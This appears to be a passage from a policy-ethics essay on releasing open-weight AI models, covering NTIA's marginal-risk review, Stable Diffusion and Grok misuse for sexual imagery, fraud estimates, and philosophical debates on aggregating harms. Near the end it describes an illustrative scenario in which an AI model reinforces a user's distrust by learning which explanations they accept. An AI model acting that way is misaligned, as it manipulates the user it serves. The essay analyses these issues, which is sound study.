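NTIA, the US agency that reviewed open weights for the president in July 2024, also based its analysis on marginal risk. *Societal Risks and Well-Being*, a chapter of that review, concluded that open-weight models had increased the risk of abuse imagery beyond that posed by closed models and older technology. Users could make unlimited realistic images quickly and at almost no cost, enough to overwhelm moderators and police. According to NTIA, most abuse imagery came from open-weight models, although the fake images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed one.

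The evidence on disinformation was mixed. People were already using open-weight text models to write it, but some researchers argued that propagandists struggle mainly to reach an audience, which cheaper text doesn't help them do. NTIA's main example of voice cloning was a series of robocalls in January 2024 that imitated President Biden and discouraged people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. Whoever made the recording used a proprietary model, so withholding weights would not have prevented the calls.

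NTIA nonetheless advised the government not to restrict weights "at this time". The finding and the advice are compatible mainly because they concern different models. In his executive order, President Biden had asked about "dual-use foundation models", which NTIA took to start at 10 billion parameters. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million, and the largest version of Stable Diffusion 3 had 8 billion. As NTIA's *Policy Approaches* points out, people make abuse imagery with models well below the threshold, so a restriction on larger models would not have covered those.

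NTIA's definition of marginal risk was also narrower than the one Kapoor and colleagues used. NTIA's *Background* chapter lists three conditions. The risk must be greater than that from closed models, greater than that from other technologies and smaller AI models, and additional to the risk from weights already in circulation, so that it comes from future releases. Abuse imagery fails the second condition, because small models can produce it. It probably fails the third too, since people already had Stable Diffusion on their own computers. NTIA could therefore find that small open-weight models had done a great deal of harm and still not consider that a reason to block the next large one.

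NTIA's other reason was that it expected restrictions to slow research on safety and bias and to drive talent and investment abroad, while developers in other countries could go on publishing. It also admitted that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult" (quoted in Nextgov, *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House*, 2024). NTIA (2024) proposed that the government instead collect evidence, set thresholds for specific warning signs, and consider restrictions if the evidence warranted them. It recognised that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence for withholding a model may arrive only after its release.

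NTIA's 2024 reasoning about model size also doesn't fully apply to video. One version of Wan 2.1, an Alibaba video generator that is popular for explicit material, has 14 billion parameters, so NTIA's threshold would no longer exclude every model that people use for such material.

### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

The history of Stable Diffusion is the nearest substitute for a controlled experiment on withholding a model, which nobody can run. Its developer, Stability AI, filtered explicit images out of the training data for the second generation but not for the first.

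Stability AI released the 1.x models between August and October 2022, after training them on loosely curated web images that included pornography and some child abuse material. Version 2.0 followed in November 2022, and for this one the company removed adult content from the data. SDXL came out in July 2023. Stability AI did not disclose how it had treated explicit images in SDXL's training data, but Kamachee and colleagues think it had gone back to including them. They searched Civitai for explicit material from each generation:

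| Generation | Explicit images in training data | Models tagged as explicit | Explicit models per ordinary model | Hits for explicit images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | Included | 37,075 | 0.49 | over 179,000 |
| 2.x | Filtered | 186 | 0.20 | 128 |
| SDXL | Not disclosed, probably included | 19,015 | 0.69 | at least 300,000 |

The number of explicit models fell about 200-fold between the first and second generations, then rose about 100-fold with SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues report a strong association between filtering and lower explicit use, but say changes in the models' design or users' tastes may also have contributed.

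The reported ratios suggest that these other factors could be large. If 1.x had 0.49 explicit models for every ordinary one, it had about 76,000 ordinary models, while 2.x had about 900, so ordinary models also fell by a factor of about 80. Relative to ordinary use, explicit use fell by a factor of only 2.5. The rest of the drop occurred because hardly anyone built on 2.x for any purpose.

The filter may have caused some of that unpopularity. One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned 2.0 "because it can not generate any NSFW content". Another called it poor for celebrities and artists too, which a filter for nudity doesn't obviously explain. Stability AI had at the same time replaced the text encoder, which interprets the user's prompt. *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023) records that the filter was much more lenient in version 2.1. The count of 186 covers the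 whole second generation, so loosening the filter clearly didn't bring back the makers of explicit models.

Tests of the models' output are better evidence of the filter's effect because they don't depend on which model people like. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) tested several generations of Stable Diffusion with the same kinds of prompts. Version 1.5 consistently produced many unsafe images, while 2.1 produced fewer sexual images when the prompt was openly sexual, though prompts about art could still lead to nudity. The filter therefore changed what the model would readily make, but it can't account for the whole difference on Civitai. Filtering also doesn't always work this well. Alibaba reports that it filtered Wan's training data, without giving details, but Wan is one of the most popular models for explicit video.

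Stability AI published the weights of all three generations, so this comparison is about changing a model rather than withholding its weights. Anyone could download 2.x, but almost nobody used it for explicit images, so a developer can release an image generator openly without adding much to this harm. But there is no sign that 2.x reduced the total amount of abuse imagery, because people who disliked it could keep using 1.5. Withholding 2.x would not have reduced the total either, for the same reason.

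Withholding Stable Diffusion 1.x might have made a real difference, because nothing comparable was available for download in August 2022. OpenAI had released DALL-E 2, which also made nearly photorealistic images, that April, but it kept the model on its own servers, filtered the training data, blocked prompts that named celebrities and suspended suspicious users. Some people still got explicit images out of it. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make abuse imagery of particular people, though misuse of a closed model is harder for outsiders to see. A month after Stable Diffusion's release, users had DreamBooth, a fine-tuning technique that teaches an image generator what someone looks like from three to five photographs.

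The best chance to prevent harm was therefore probably to withhold the first model of its kind. It is hard to say how long the benefit would have lasted, because the weights could have leaked or another developer might have published a similar model within a year.

### What happened with Grok

A company that keeps its model's weights private may still allow harmful uses. Grok is a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, it gained a feature that let users of the social network X edit any posted picture with one click, and many used it to digitally undress people.

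The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, analysed a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. CCDH's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) reports that 65% of the sample was sexualised, which implies about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. CCDH defined "sexualised" broadly, counting any realistic picture of a person in underwear or swimwear. It also didn't see the prompts or the original pictures, so it could not tell how many of the people had consented.

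The researcher Genevieve Oh counted 7,751 sexualised images in one hour on 8 January, which Kamachee and colleagues cite as the peak. CCDH's total of 3 million images in 11 days averages about 11,400 an hour. An average can't exceed the peak, so the two must have counted differently, and neither figure measures how many images were abusive. Still, even a small fraction of CCDH's total would mean a very large number of victims.

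Weeks earlier, Grok had seemed less associated with explicit content than the open-weight video generators. When Kamachee and colleagues searched Reddit in November 2025, Grok's share of the explicit discussions was 0.58 times its share of the ordinary ones, compared with 1.39 times for Wan. This changed within days because Grok's developer decided to add one feature.

A company that keeps its weights private can prevent misuse, but it has to choose to. xAI limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January. Stability AI could not have imposed such limits on copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on other people's computers. A closed service can also help to identify offenders. Masnick and Bode, who write for the technology blog Techdirt, report that police have arrested several people for making child abuse imagery with Grok, in some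 cases after X reported them to NCMEC. But Hutchinson reports in *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026) that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found Grok still generating banned content in September 2026, despite the restrictions.

The episode also shows a weakness in judging an open-weight model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond existing tools. Those tools can change after the weights are released. While anyone on X could use Grok to undress a classmate in a photo with one click, an open-weight model that did the same seemed to add little risk. But xAI could restrict Grok at any time, and people who wanted such images could then return to open-weight models that nobody can restrict. The permissiveness of a closed model is therefore a poor reason to release weights permanently.

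Comparing models only by capability is also misleading. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive checks for open-weight models that are more capable than the best closed ones. By that test, Stable Diffusion 1.x would have needed no special attention, because DALL-E 2 was already about as capable. The important difference was that DALL-E 2 usually refused harmful requests.

### Do older releases make new restraint pointless?

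Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. The argument is that someone who wants to make abuse imagery already has Stable Diffusion and Wan, so a developer who withholds a new model gives up its benefits and protects nobody. The second generation of Stable Diffusion supports the argument, since users who disliked it had an alternative.

One reply is that even small obstacles stop many people. A large share of those who make fake sexual images are teenagers with little technical skill, who may give up if the process takes an afternoon. Kamachee and colleagues compare this with online piracy. Determined users can always find a pirated film, but a study cited in their paper concluded that removing pirate links from search results raises legal sales by 11–14%. The comparison is reasonable, but it supports having model hosts delete models built for abuse,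 which makes existing models harder to find, much as removing links did for pirated films. Withholding a new model leaves the old ones just as easy to find.

Withholding a new model can still prevent harm if the model can do things that older ones can't. Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes still images, so its release didn't make it pointless to withhold video generators. Nobody could have used the image generators of 2022 to make realistic abuse videos in the quantities that the IWF found in 2025. The argument that earlier releases make withholding pointless is much stronger for text. An old text model can already write a polite email about a fake invoice, so withholding a better one would hardly affect that scam. A newer model might matter more for scams that need weeks of convincing conversation, but this would need testing.

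Early releases also shape what people build later. LAION-5B, the collection of web images used to train Stable Diffusion, came out in March 2022. Researchers found child abuse material in it in December 2023, and its creators published a cleaned version in August 2024. By then developers had trained many models on the original, and people still use some of them. This is a reason to be careful about releasing the first model of a new kind, though the case for caution is much weaker for later models that add little.

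### Can the total risk creep upward unnoticed?

If a developer compares each new model only with the last one, each increase in risk can look small. Under a rule that lets each release add up to 5% to the existing risk, ten releases could raise the risk by 63%. The risk grows faster when several developers release models at once. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of ten companies that each increase the risk by 1% in a month, and so by about 10% together. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this accumulation a "boiling frog" dynamic.

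Some developers assess a model's risk by comparing it with other available models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety policies of 13 AI organisations and found that at least six refer to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Some of these policies allow a company to weaken its own protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. The paper remarks that an aircraft manufacturer could hardly persuade a regulator to accept lower safety standards because a competitor had caused more deaths. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models after judging that they were not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises this approach as "based on a moving target".

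Open weights make the problem worse because a developer can remove a closed model from the comparison by withdrawing it, but an open-weight model stays available. Each open release therefore permanently raises the baseline for judging the next, which is why *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to justify open releases by comparison with earlier ones. Williams and colleagues add that a second model with the same abilities may still cause harm, because some harms grow with the number of users. For example, an image generator that is easier to install could increase abuse even if its pictures are no better.

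Defenders of marginal risk can reply that the comparison prevents open-weight models from being restricted more tightly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits, an outcome NTIA wanted to avoid. NTIA added that the existence of equally unsafe models doesn't make it wise to distribute another. Developers can also keep the comparison and specify the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* asks them to state whether they are comparing a model with the technology of, say, 2023 or with the most dangerous models already available. The first comparison would reveal the 63%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends expressing the increase in absolute numbers, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. Similarly, 5% more fraud could mean many thousands of extra victims.

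But a fixed baseline can't show what withholding one model would achieve. In the example, refusing the eleventh release would prevent a further rise of up to 5% but leave the earlier 63% rise in place. The worry about creeping risk therefore supports limiting the total before the releases begin. It gives much less support for waiting until the total is high and then blaming the latest model for all of it.

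Everyday harms are easier to track than catastrophes. Williams and colleagues note that the absolute risk of a catastrophe is hard to estimate because such events are rare. Fraud and abuse imagery occur every day, and the FBI and the IWF publish counts of them, so someone would probably notice a large rise, but tracing it to a particular release is harder.

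## Can many moderate harms add up to a case for restriction?

People who want to withhold models because of diffuse harm argue that individual losses add up. Losing $40,000 is just as bad for each victim whether there is one or there are thousands. Each additional loss makes the total worse, and at some number the total is as bad as a catastrophe. So if a small chance of a catastrophe can justify withholding a model, the near certainty of an equally bad total should justify it too.

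OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019 depended on adding up moderate harms. Every misuse it listed was moderate, so the list was alarming only because OpenAI expected so many incidents.

Critics can resist the argument in two ways. They can show that the total harm is small once we count only the harm a release causes. Or they can deny that harms to different people add up this way, at least when each harm is slight and someone else has much more at stake.

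### Estimating the yearly harm

Four factors determine how much harm a release does in a year:

*yearly harm due to a release = victims × average harm × share of cases that used open weights × share of those cases that would not otherwise have happened*

The FBI has figures on the first two factors for internet crime in the United States. In 2025 it received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with an average loss of about $39,900 and a total loss of $893 million. Nobody has measured the other two factors.

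The shares in this table are therefore invented, to show how much depends on them:

| Assumption | Share using open weights | Share that would not otherwise have happened | Yearly harm due to open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 | 0.2 | about $54 million |
| High | 0.6 | 0.5 | about $268 million |

Now suppose, again using an invented figure, that open weights also bring a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster that does $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, almost twice the low estimate for fraud but well under half the high one. Fraud is the larger harm only if the two unknown shares multiply to more than about 0.11. Both 0.06 (0.3 × 0.2) and 0.30 (0.6 × 0.5) are plausible guesses for that product, so the evidence can't show which harm is larger.

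The comparison depends just as much on the chance of disaster. At 1 in 10,000, the expected damage falls to $10 million, below both estimates for fraud, and at 1 in 100 it rises to $1 billion, more than the FBI's $893 million total.

These sums also treat all open-weight models as one. A developer deciding about a single model needs to know what share of scammers would use that model, and what share of those would give up without it. Suppose ten interchangeable text models split the open-weight scams in the low estimate equally, so that each accounts for 3% of all cases. If one developer withheld its model, nearly all its scammers would switch to the other nine, so perhaps only 2% of their scams would be prevented. The formula then gives a saving of about $0.5 million for one model. Adding up that figure for all ten models gives about $5 million, a tenth of the $54 million that withholding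 them all together would save. A developer acting alone and a legislature acting on all developers can therefore reach very different totals from the same facts.

Measuring harm in money also leaves out abuse imagery, the harm most clearly linked to open weights, because it has no market price. Omitting it amounts to valuing that harm at zero. Putting a price on it would require a moral judgement about how bad it is for a child or an adult to appear in such an image. Even for fraud, dollars are a rough measure, since a loss of $40,000 may ruin one victim and only annoy another.

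### The same reasoning applied to pandemics

The expected harm of a catastrophe is calculated the same way, with a small probability in place of a large number of incidents. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated that publishing the weights of models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, with a lot of uncertainty. In most years there would be no such deaths, because the estimate comes mainly from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people.

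Greenblatt thinks open weights at this level would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase about three times as large, or for some of the pandemics to be much deadlier than COVID-19. He says the number depends heavily on how many would-be bioterrorists are at least slightly competent, and that one widely reported attack might inspire others.

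At $1 million to $10 million per life, Greenblatt's estimate is equivalent to $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Even the lower figure is more than 100 times the FBI's $893 million. The FBI counts only complaints made in the United States, while a pandemic would kill people everywhere, but if worldwide losses were ten times higher, the lower figure would still be more than ten times as large. If Greenblatt is roughly right, the two unknown shares don't matter for a text model of this kind, because the pandemic risk exceeds the fraud even if open weights caused all of it. Image generators can't help anyone make a virus, though, so nearly all the harm to count for them is diffuse.

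Greenblatt's baseline is a world in which nobody publishes such weights and closed models have good safeguards against helping with biological weapons. The estimate would be lower if closed models helped terrorists anyway, or if the companies that sell synthetic DNA screened their orders and customers properly. He thinks such screening could remove most of the risk at this level of capability.

Adding up expected harms doesn't automatically favour restriction, even when the harm is a pandemic. Greenblatt would not campaign for or against releasing such open-weight models. He puts the chance that AI systems take over from humans at roughly 30%, and he thinks open weights reduce that danger by helping outside safety researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do. He judges that this benefit probably outweighs the deaths, which he calls "a large tax in blood". One reader replied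 that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's large open-weight models and mostly worked with smaller ones. Even a small change in the risk of takeover can outweigh 100,000 deaths a year in this kind of calculation, but nobody has measured how much open weights change that risk.

### Jones and the football match

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a man, Jones, trapped in a television station's transmitter room during a World Cup match. Equipment has fallen on his arm and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him now by interrupting the broadcast, which millions of people are watching, or leave him in pain until the match ends. Scanlon held that they must free Jones at once and that the number of viewers makes no difference.

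Scanlon's explanation comes from contractualism, his theory of right and wrong. Under it, an act is wrong if any principle allowing it could reasonably be rejected by somebody because of how it would affect them. In his 1998 version, each person's objection is weighed only against the strongest single objection on the other side. Jones can object to an hour of agony, while each viewer can object only to missing part of a match. The viewers can't combine their objections, because nobody suffers the combined loss.

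On this view, someone who receives spam is like a viewer, because each person loses only a few seconds even if a billion people receive it. A child whose classmates pass around a fake sexual image of them and a retired person who has lost $112,000 to a scammer are much more like Jones, because each has a serious complaint regardless of how many others are harmed.

Refusing ever to add up different people's claims has strange results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a lifeguard who can reach only one of two rocks before the tide covers them, with five swimmers on one and a single swimmer on the other. Each swimmer has the same objection to being left to drown, so if numbers don't count, the lifeguard might as well toss a coin. In another example, either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. The one person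 has the strongest individual complaint, but it is hard to believe that one person's extra day of agony should outweigh almost a hundred years of it for a million people.

Scanlon now agrees that the bar was a mistake. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), he argues that ignoring numbers conflicts with contractualism's basic idea, which is to justify principles by taking everyone's reasons into account. In his new version, equal claims on opposite sides balance each other one by one. The lifeguard should save the five because the single swimmer's claim balances only one of theirs and leaves the other four unopposed.

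Scanlon still thinks Jones's colleagues should free him, but for a different reason. Claims add up only if they are relevant to the decision, and the viewers' enjoyment isn't relevant to whether someone should leave Jones in agony. But if the station needs to switch off the transmitter for routine maintenance, the viewers' enjoyment is a reason to do it when few people are watching. Similarly, the inconvenience to hobbyists might be a good reason against delaying a harmless AI model by a month, but it would be a much worse reason for publishing a model that people will use to make sexual images of children.

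Scanlon also says he knows of no "satisfactory general account" of when many lesser burdens outweigh a few greater ones. His revised theory still limits the role of lesser burdens. They can count against rejecting a principle, but their total isn't a reason that any one person has for rejecting it. The combined annoyance of spam therefore can't be the complaint that rules out releasing a model someone gravely needs.

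### From a death to a headache

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues that enough small harms can outweigh anything, including a death. He compares harms in small steps. One death is less bad than some very large number of severe mutilations, which is less bad than a still larger number of slightly lesser injuries. The chain continues through broken ankles and mild sprains to mild headaches. If each step is right, and if "better than" carries over from one step to the next, then one death is less bad than some enormous number of mild headaches.

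The same chain of comparisons applies to fraud and spam. One ruined retirement seems less bad than a thousand losses of half that size, and these seem less bad than a million losses of $1,000. After enough steps, we reach a very large number of people who each lose a few seconds to a junk email. Someone who denies that spam can ever matter as much as a ruined retirement must reject one of the steps or deny that "better than" is transitive. Both are hard, and rejecting a step means naming a harm so bad that no number of slightly smaller harms could outweigh it.

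Norcross also argues that most people already accept this kind of trade-off. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would very probably save many lives each year, yet few people think the government is obliged to impose one. The main benefit of driving faster is convenience, spread over many drivers. If that convenience can outweigh deaths, then many small benefits can together outweigh the gravest harms.

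One might distinguish road deaths from abuse imagery because drivers accept the risk and share the benefits, whereas a child who appears in the imagery has done neither. Norcross finds this kind of argument too weak in the case of speed limits, because cars also kill pedestrians, children and people who breathe the exhaust. He also considers whether it matters that the government only lets the victims die, whereas someone in his headache example kills an innocent person. This difference would settle the matter only if killing one person were worse than letting any number die. If it is only ten or a hundred times worse, then letting enough people die is still worse than killing one.

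Enough fraud in total would count against releasing a model, even if the developer is less responsible for it than the scammers. Developers are commonly defended on the grounds that the scammer commits the fraud and the developer merely publishes a tool. The developer may well be less responsible, which would be a reason to count the harm at a tenth or a hundredth of its full weight when judging the developer, but not to ignore it.

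Norcross's view is the best support for counting spam, but it also gives the most weight to small benefits. Anyone who counts the few seconds each recipient loses to spam must also count the few minutes each student saves by using an open-weight model. The speed limit example shows that such small benefits can together outweigh even deaths. Adding up all the harms and benefits therefore doesn't favour either side until someone has measured both totals.

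### Counting only the claims that are large enough

Many people hold a view between Scanlon's old one and Norcross's. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) notes that many of us would save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. His principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, is meant to explain both judgements. Philosophers call views of this kind limited or partial aggregation.

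Under the principle in *On Limited Aggregation*, everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help, and claims compete when nobody can satisfy all of them. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off they would be without help. It is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim it competes with. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

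Whether a harm is relevant depends on what a person could decently ask for. According to Voorhoeve, nobody may prefer saving their own finger to saving a stranger's life, so a lost finger doesn't count against a death. *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2015) applies a similar idea to public spending on health. Paraplegia is serious enough to count against a death, but a headache isn't.

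A victim of abuse imagery clearly has a relevant claim against almost any benefit of a release. So does someone who loses their savings, though a $50 loss would probably not count if a seriously ill person needed the model. The harm of spam counts against benefits that are about as small, but not against preventing a death. If a text model only sent spam and saved other people a little typing, under Voorhoeve's principle we could add up the minutes lost and the minutes saved.

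Horton objects that views of this kind face a "fatal dilemma" because they make the ranking of two groups depend on other people in strange ways. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* describes the two sides of the dilemma. On some versions of these views, a losing group can become the winning one even though the other group gains more and stronger claims. On others, combining two winning groups can produce a losing group.

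An invented example shows the first problem. A rescuer can save either a first group of 1,000 people from each losing a finger or a second group of ten people from each losing a leg. Suppose that losing a finger is relevant to losing a leg but not to a death, and that 1,000 fingers outweigh ten legs. The rescuer should then save the first group. Now add two people to the first group, one who would otherwise die and one who would otherwise lose a leg, and add one person to the second group who would otherwise die. The first group has gained more, so the case for saving it should be stronger. But the fingers no longer count, because the second group now includes a death. That leaves one death and one leg in the first group against one death and ten legs in the second, so the rescuer should save the second group instead.

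Regulators could run into this problem if they judged several models together. Suppose they want to restrict an image generator and a text model with a single rule. The victims of abuse imagery have such strong claims that the minor conveniences of both models would not count, even though the text model doesn't make images. If the regulators considered the text model alone, its conveniences might count. This is a good reason to judge different kinds of model separately, whatever one thinks of limited aggregation.

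*Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* defends limited aggregation, offering a solution meant to work no matter what makes a small claim irrelevant. Horton has also argued that limited aggregation gives unacceptable verdicts when people face risks and make several decisions in a row, as developers do when they release one model after another. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same conflict arises without risk, so risk isn't its source. Wu thinks we should give up certain principles about how choices at different times must fit together, because they also clash with other plausible judgements.

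The dispute is unresolved. *Partial aggregation in ethics* (Horton, 2021) begins with the two questions that sustain it: whether enough people facing paralysis could have a better case for rescue than one person facing death, and whether enough people with a migraine could. Many people answer yes to the first and no to the second. Limited aggregation preserves both answers but has some odd results, which full aggregation avoids by giving up the second answer.

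### Harms that no single release causes

In these disputes it is clear who would cause or prevent the harm, but the philosopher Derek Parfit studied cases in which many people each contribute an amount too small to notice. In one, a thousand torturers each press a button that sends a tiny extra current to each of a thousand victims. No torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse, but together they cause every victim severe pain. Parfit concluded that each torturer acts wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together harm people.

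Parfit's case adds up what many people do to the same victim. Every victim in it is in severe pain, so someone can accept his conclusion and still deny that a billion trivial harms outweigh one grave one. Harassment can also concentrate many small acts on one victim. A thousand insults may do little harm if each goes to a different person, but they can drive someone out of a school or a job if they all go to that person. The harm from a fake sexual image shared by thousands of strangers also falls on one person. Victims of such harms can have a strong claim even if each act is small.

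Parfit's reasoning also applies to developers. Suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. Each shooter can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Two companies that publish equally capable video generators in the same week are in a similar position. The last factor in the formula is close to zero for each company, since people who couldn't get one model would use the other. If both had withheld their models, much of the resulting abuse might not have happened. The formula works for a single release, but applying it separately to each release can excuse every member of a group that together does great harm.

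The comparison with the two shooters doesn't hold once the earlier weights are public. If every developer now withheld image generators similar to Stable Diffusion 1.5, the existing copies would still work. A developer who publishes another such model today is adding to a harm that today's developers could not prevent even by acting together. That developer has a much better excuse than one who points to a competitor about to release a similar model.

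One company that quietly withholds its model may achieve nothing, even when developers could still prevent the harm together. Scanlon discusses this problem in connection with Parfit's pollution examples and argues that when no shared rule exists, people must make some effort to get one established, as well as doing the right thing privately. For an AI company, this would mean saying publicly that it will withhold a certain kind of model if others do, and supporting a rule that also binds its competitors. Doing so would also answer the worry that one company's restraint just sends its users elsewhere.

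### Unknown victims and small risks

When a developer publishes a model, nobody knows who its victims will be. Suppose an image generator will lead to abuse imagery of 100 children in a country with 10 million children. Before the release, each child faces a risk of 1 in 100,000. If a child's claim is only as strong as that risk, every child has a small claim, which even modest benefits might outweigh under limited aggregation. If the strength of a claim instead depends on what will happen to the child, each of the 100 victims has a very strong claim, even though we can't identify them yet.

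Norcross gives a good reason to take the second approach, which is that a death matters no less when we don't know the victim's name. In his example, a disaster has killed nearly everyone in New York City, and the governor wants the few survivors dead. Dropping a hydrogen bomb on the city without finding out who they were would be no better than the terrible act of finding them, writing down their names and killing them.

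Norcross (1998) argues in a later paper, *Great harms from small benefits grow*, that small risks also add up. Most people think one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since about five of them would die. He also argues that it would be better for five million people to run that risk than for all of them to have a moderate headache for a day. Together, these judgements imply that one death is better than five million such headaches. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to give up one of the two judgements, and the one about headaches seems easier to doubt. Still, people often take tiny risks for small comforts, for instance when they drive to a shop for something they could do without.

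Discounting small risks would also weaken the case for restricting models to prevent catastrophes. Greenblatt's 100,000 expected deaths a year, spread over about eight billion people, give each person a yearly risk of roughly 1 in 80,000, a little higher than the risk to each child in the example above. If potential victims of abuse imagery have only weak claims because each is unlikely to be harmed, then so do potential victims of a pandemic. Large disasters may deserve extra weight for other reasons, but not because of the risk to each person, which is similar in both cases.

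### Small benefits count too

Many benefits of open weights are small and widely spread. A student saves an hour of work, a hobbyist makes pictures without paying for a subscription, and a small company avoids some fees. If we refuse to add up small harms, we can't add up these benefits either, so a defender of open release who dismisses spam as trivial can't consistently cite millions of small conveniences.

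Refusing to add up small claims on either side usually helps the case for restricting image generators. The victims of abuse imagery have grave complaints, while most people who would lose access to the model would lose something minor. Supporters of openness would have to find users with equally strong claims. There may be some, such as a patient whose doctors need a model that keeps medical records inside the hospital, though that patient is more likely to need a text model than an image generator.

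For text models, the same bar excludes spam whenever someone on the other side has a serious need, but it does not exclude ruinous fraud. Victims of such fraud have claims strong enough to count against almost any benefit. Nobody knows how many of them lost their money because a model's weights were public.

Even when people have a strong claim to be protected from harm, we still need that missing number, because their claim doesn't support a restriction that wouldn't protect them. A child's claim could therefore be a decisive reason to restrict the first model that makes a new kind of abuse easy, but only a weak reason to restrict one that does no more than older models can.

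## Can widespread small harms build up into a catastrophe?

Small harms can make each other worse, so together they can do more damage than the sum of the separate losses. If scams lead people to ignore calls from their bank, and faked videos lead them to doubt the news, a society may cope badly with a crisis it would otherwise have survived. Someone who would restrict open weights only for catastrophic risk would then have a reason to worry about scams and faked videos too.

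### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is abrupt and has one identifiable cause, usually an AI system that is far more intelligent than humans and pursues the wrong goal. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until it collapses after a further shock that it could otherwise have withstood.

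Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as a supporter of the decisive view. Ord reserves "catastrophe" for a single decisive event and excludes "any combination of events that is bad in sum". By this definition, fraud can't become an existential catastrophe just because the total losses are enormous. But the definition allows gradual causes. A collapse that follows decades of decline still has a moment when recovery becomes impossible, and Ord himself describes climate change as the combined effect of small choices by everyone in the world. Ord and Kasirzadeh therefore seem to disagree mainly about where to look for the causes of a catastrophe, and less about what a catastrophe is.

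The accumulative route begins with local disruptions, such as a faulty automated trade or a wave of forged news. These spread because economic, political and military systems depend on one another, and they can grow as they spread. Kasirzadeh gives the example of a government that increases surveillance, citizens who resist it, and a government that responds with still more surveillance. Each round reduces society's resilience, its ability to correct itself, so the next disruption does more damage than it would have earlier. Eventually society can no longer contain a trigger, and one system after another fails.

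Local faults have spread and caused large failures in electricity grids and financial markets. The claim that small harms also make systems less resilient is more doubtful, because people usually repair a grid after it fails and sometimes improve it.

### A scenario set in 2040

Kasirzadeh describes a scenario called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, by 2040 forged media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals steal identities through household devices such as refrigerators, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs.

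Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too divided and distrustful to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Few of these pressures are moderate harms of the kind people cite against open-weight models. Identity theft and forged media are, but mass unemployment is a far larger shock, and the scenario doesn't include spam or abuse imagery. The trigger, an attack that cuts off power to billions of people, would also exceed any plausible catastrophic threshold by itself, so a rule aimed only at catastrophic risk could already cover a model that made the attack possible. The scenario supports a broader rule only if the earlier decline turned a survivable attack into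 a collapse, or if a much smaller trigger would have been enough. Kasirzadeh thinks a modest trigger could be enough, but doesn't estimate how likely that is.

Civilisations have also collapsed before without ending humanity or preventing later recovery. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any past civilisation, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread fast, but weaker evidence of permanent collapse, since most of those economies recovered.

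### What social media research adds

Kasirzadeh's argument depends on evidence that small effects accumulate. In their position paper *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) look for that evidence in research on social media. They argue that safety discussions focus on vivid disasters and single bad outputs, and so underestimate harms that depend on a long history of use, a problem they call "trajectory neglect". For example, every post in a person's feed can be acceptable even though the feed shows them a narrow range of views for years.

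Li and colleagues' main example is a person who repeatedly asks an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and keeps reinforcing them. They call this an illustrative scenario, "not evidence that such a trajectory occurs in every system".

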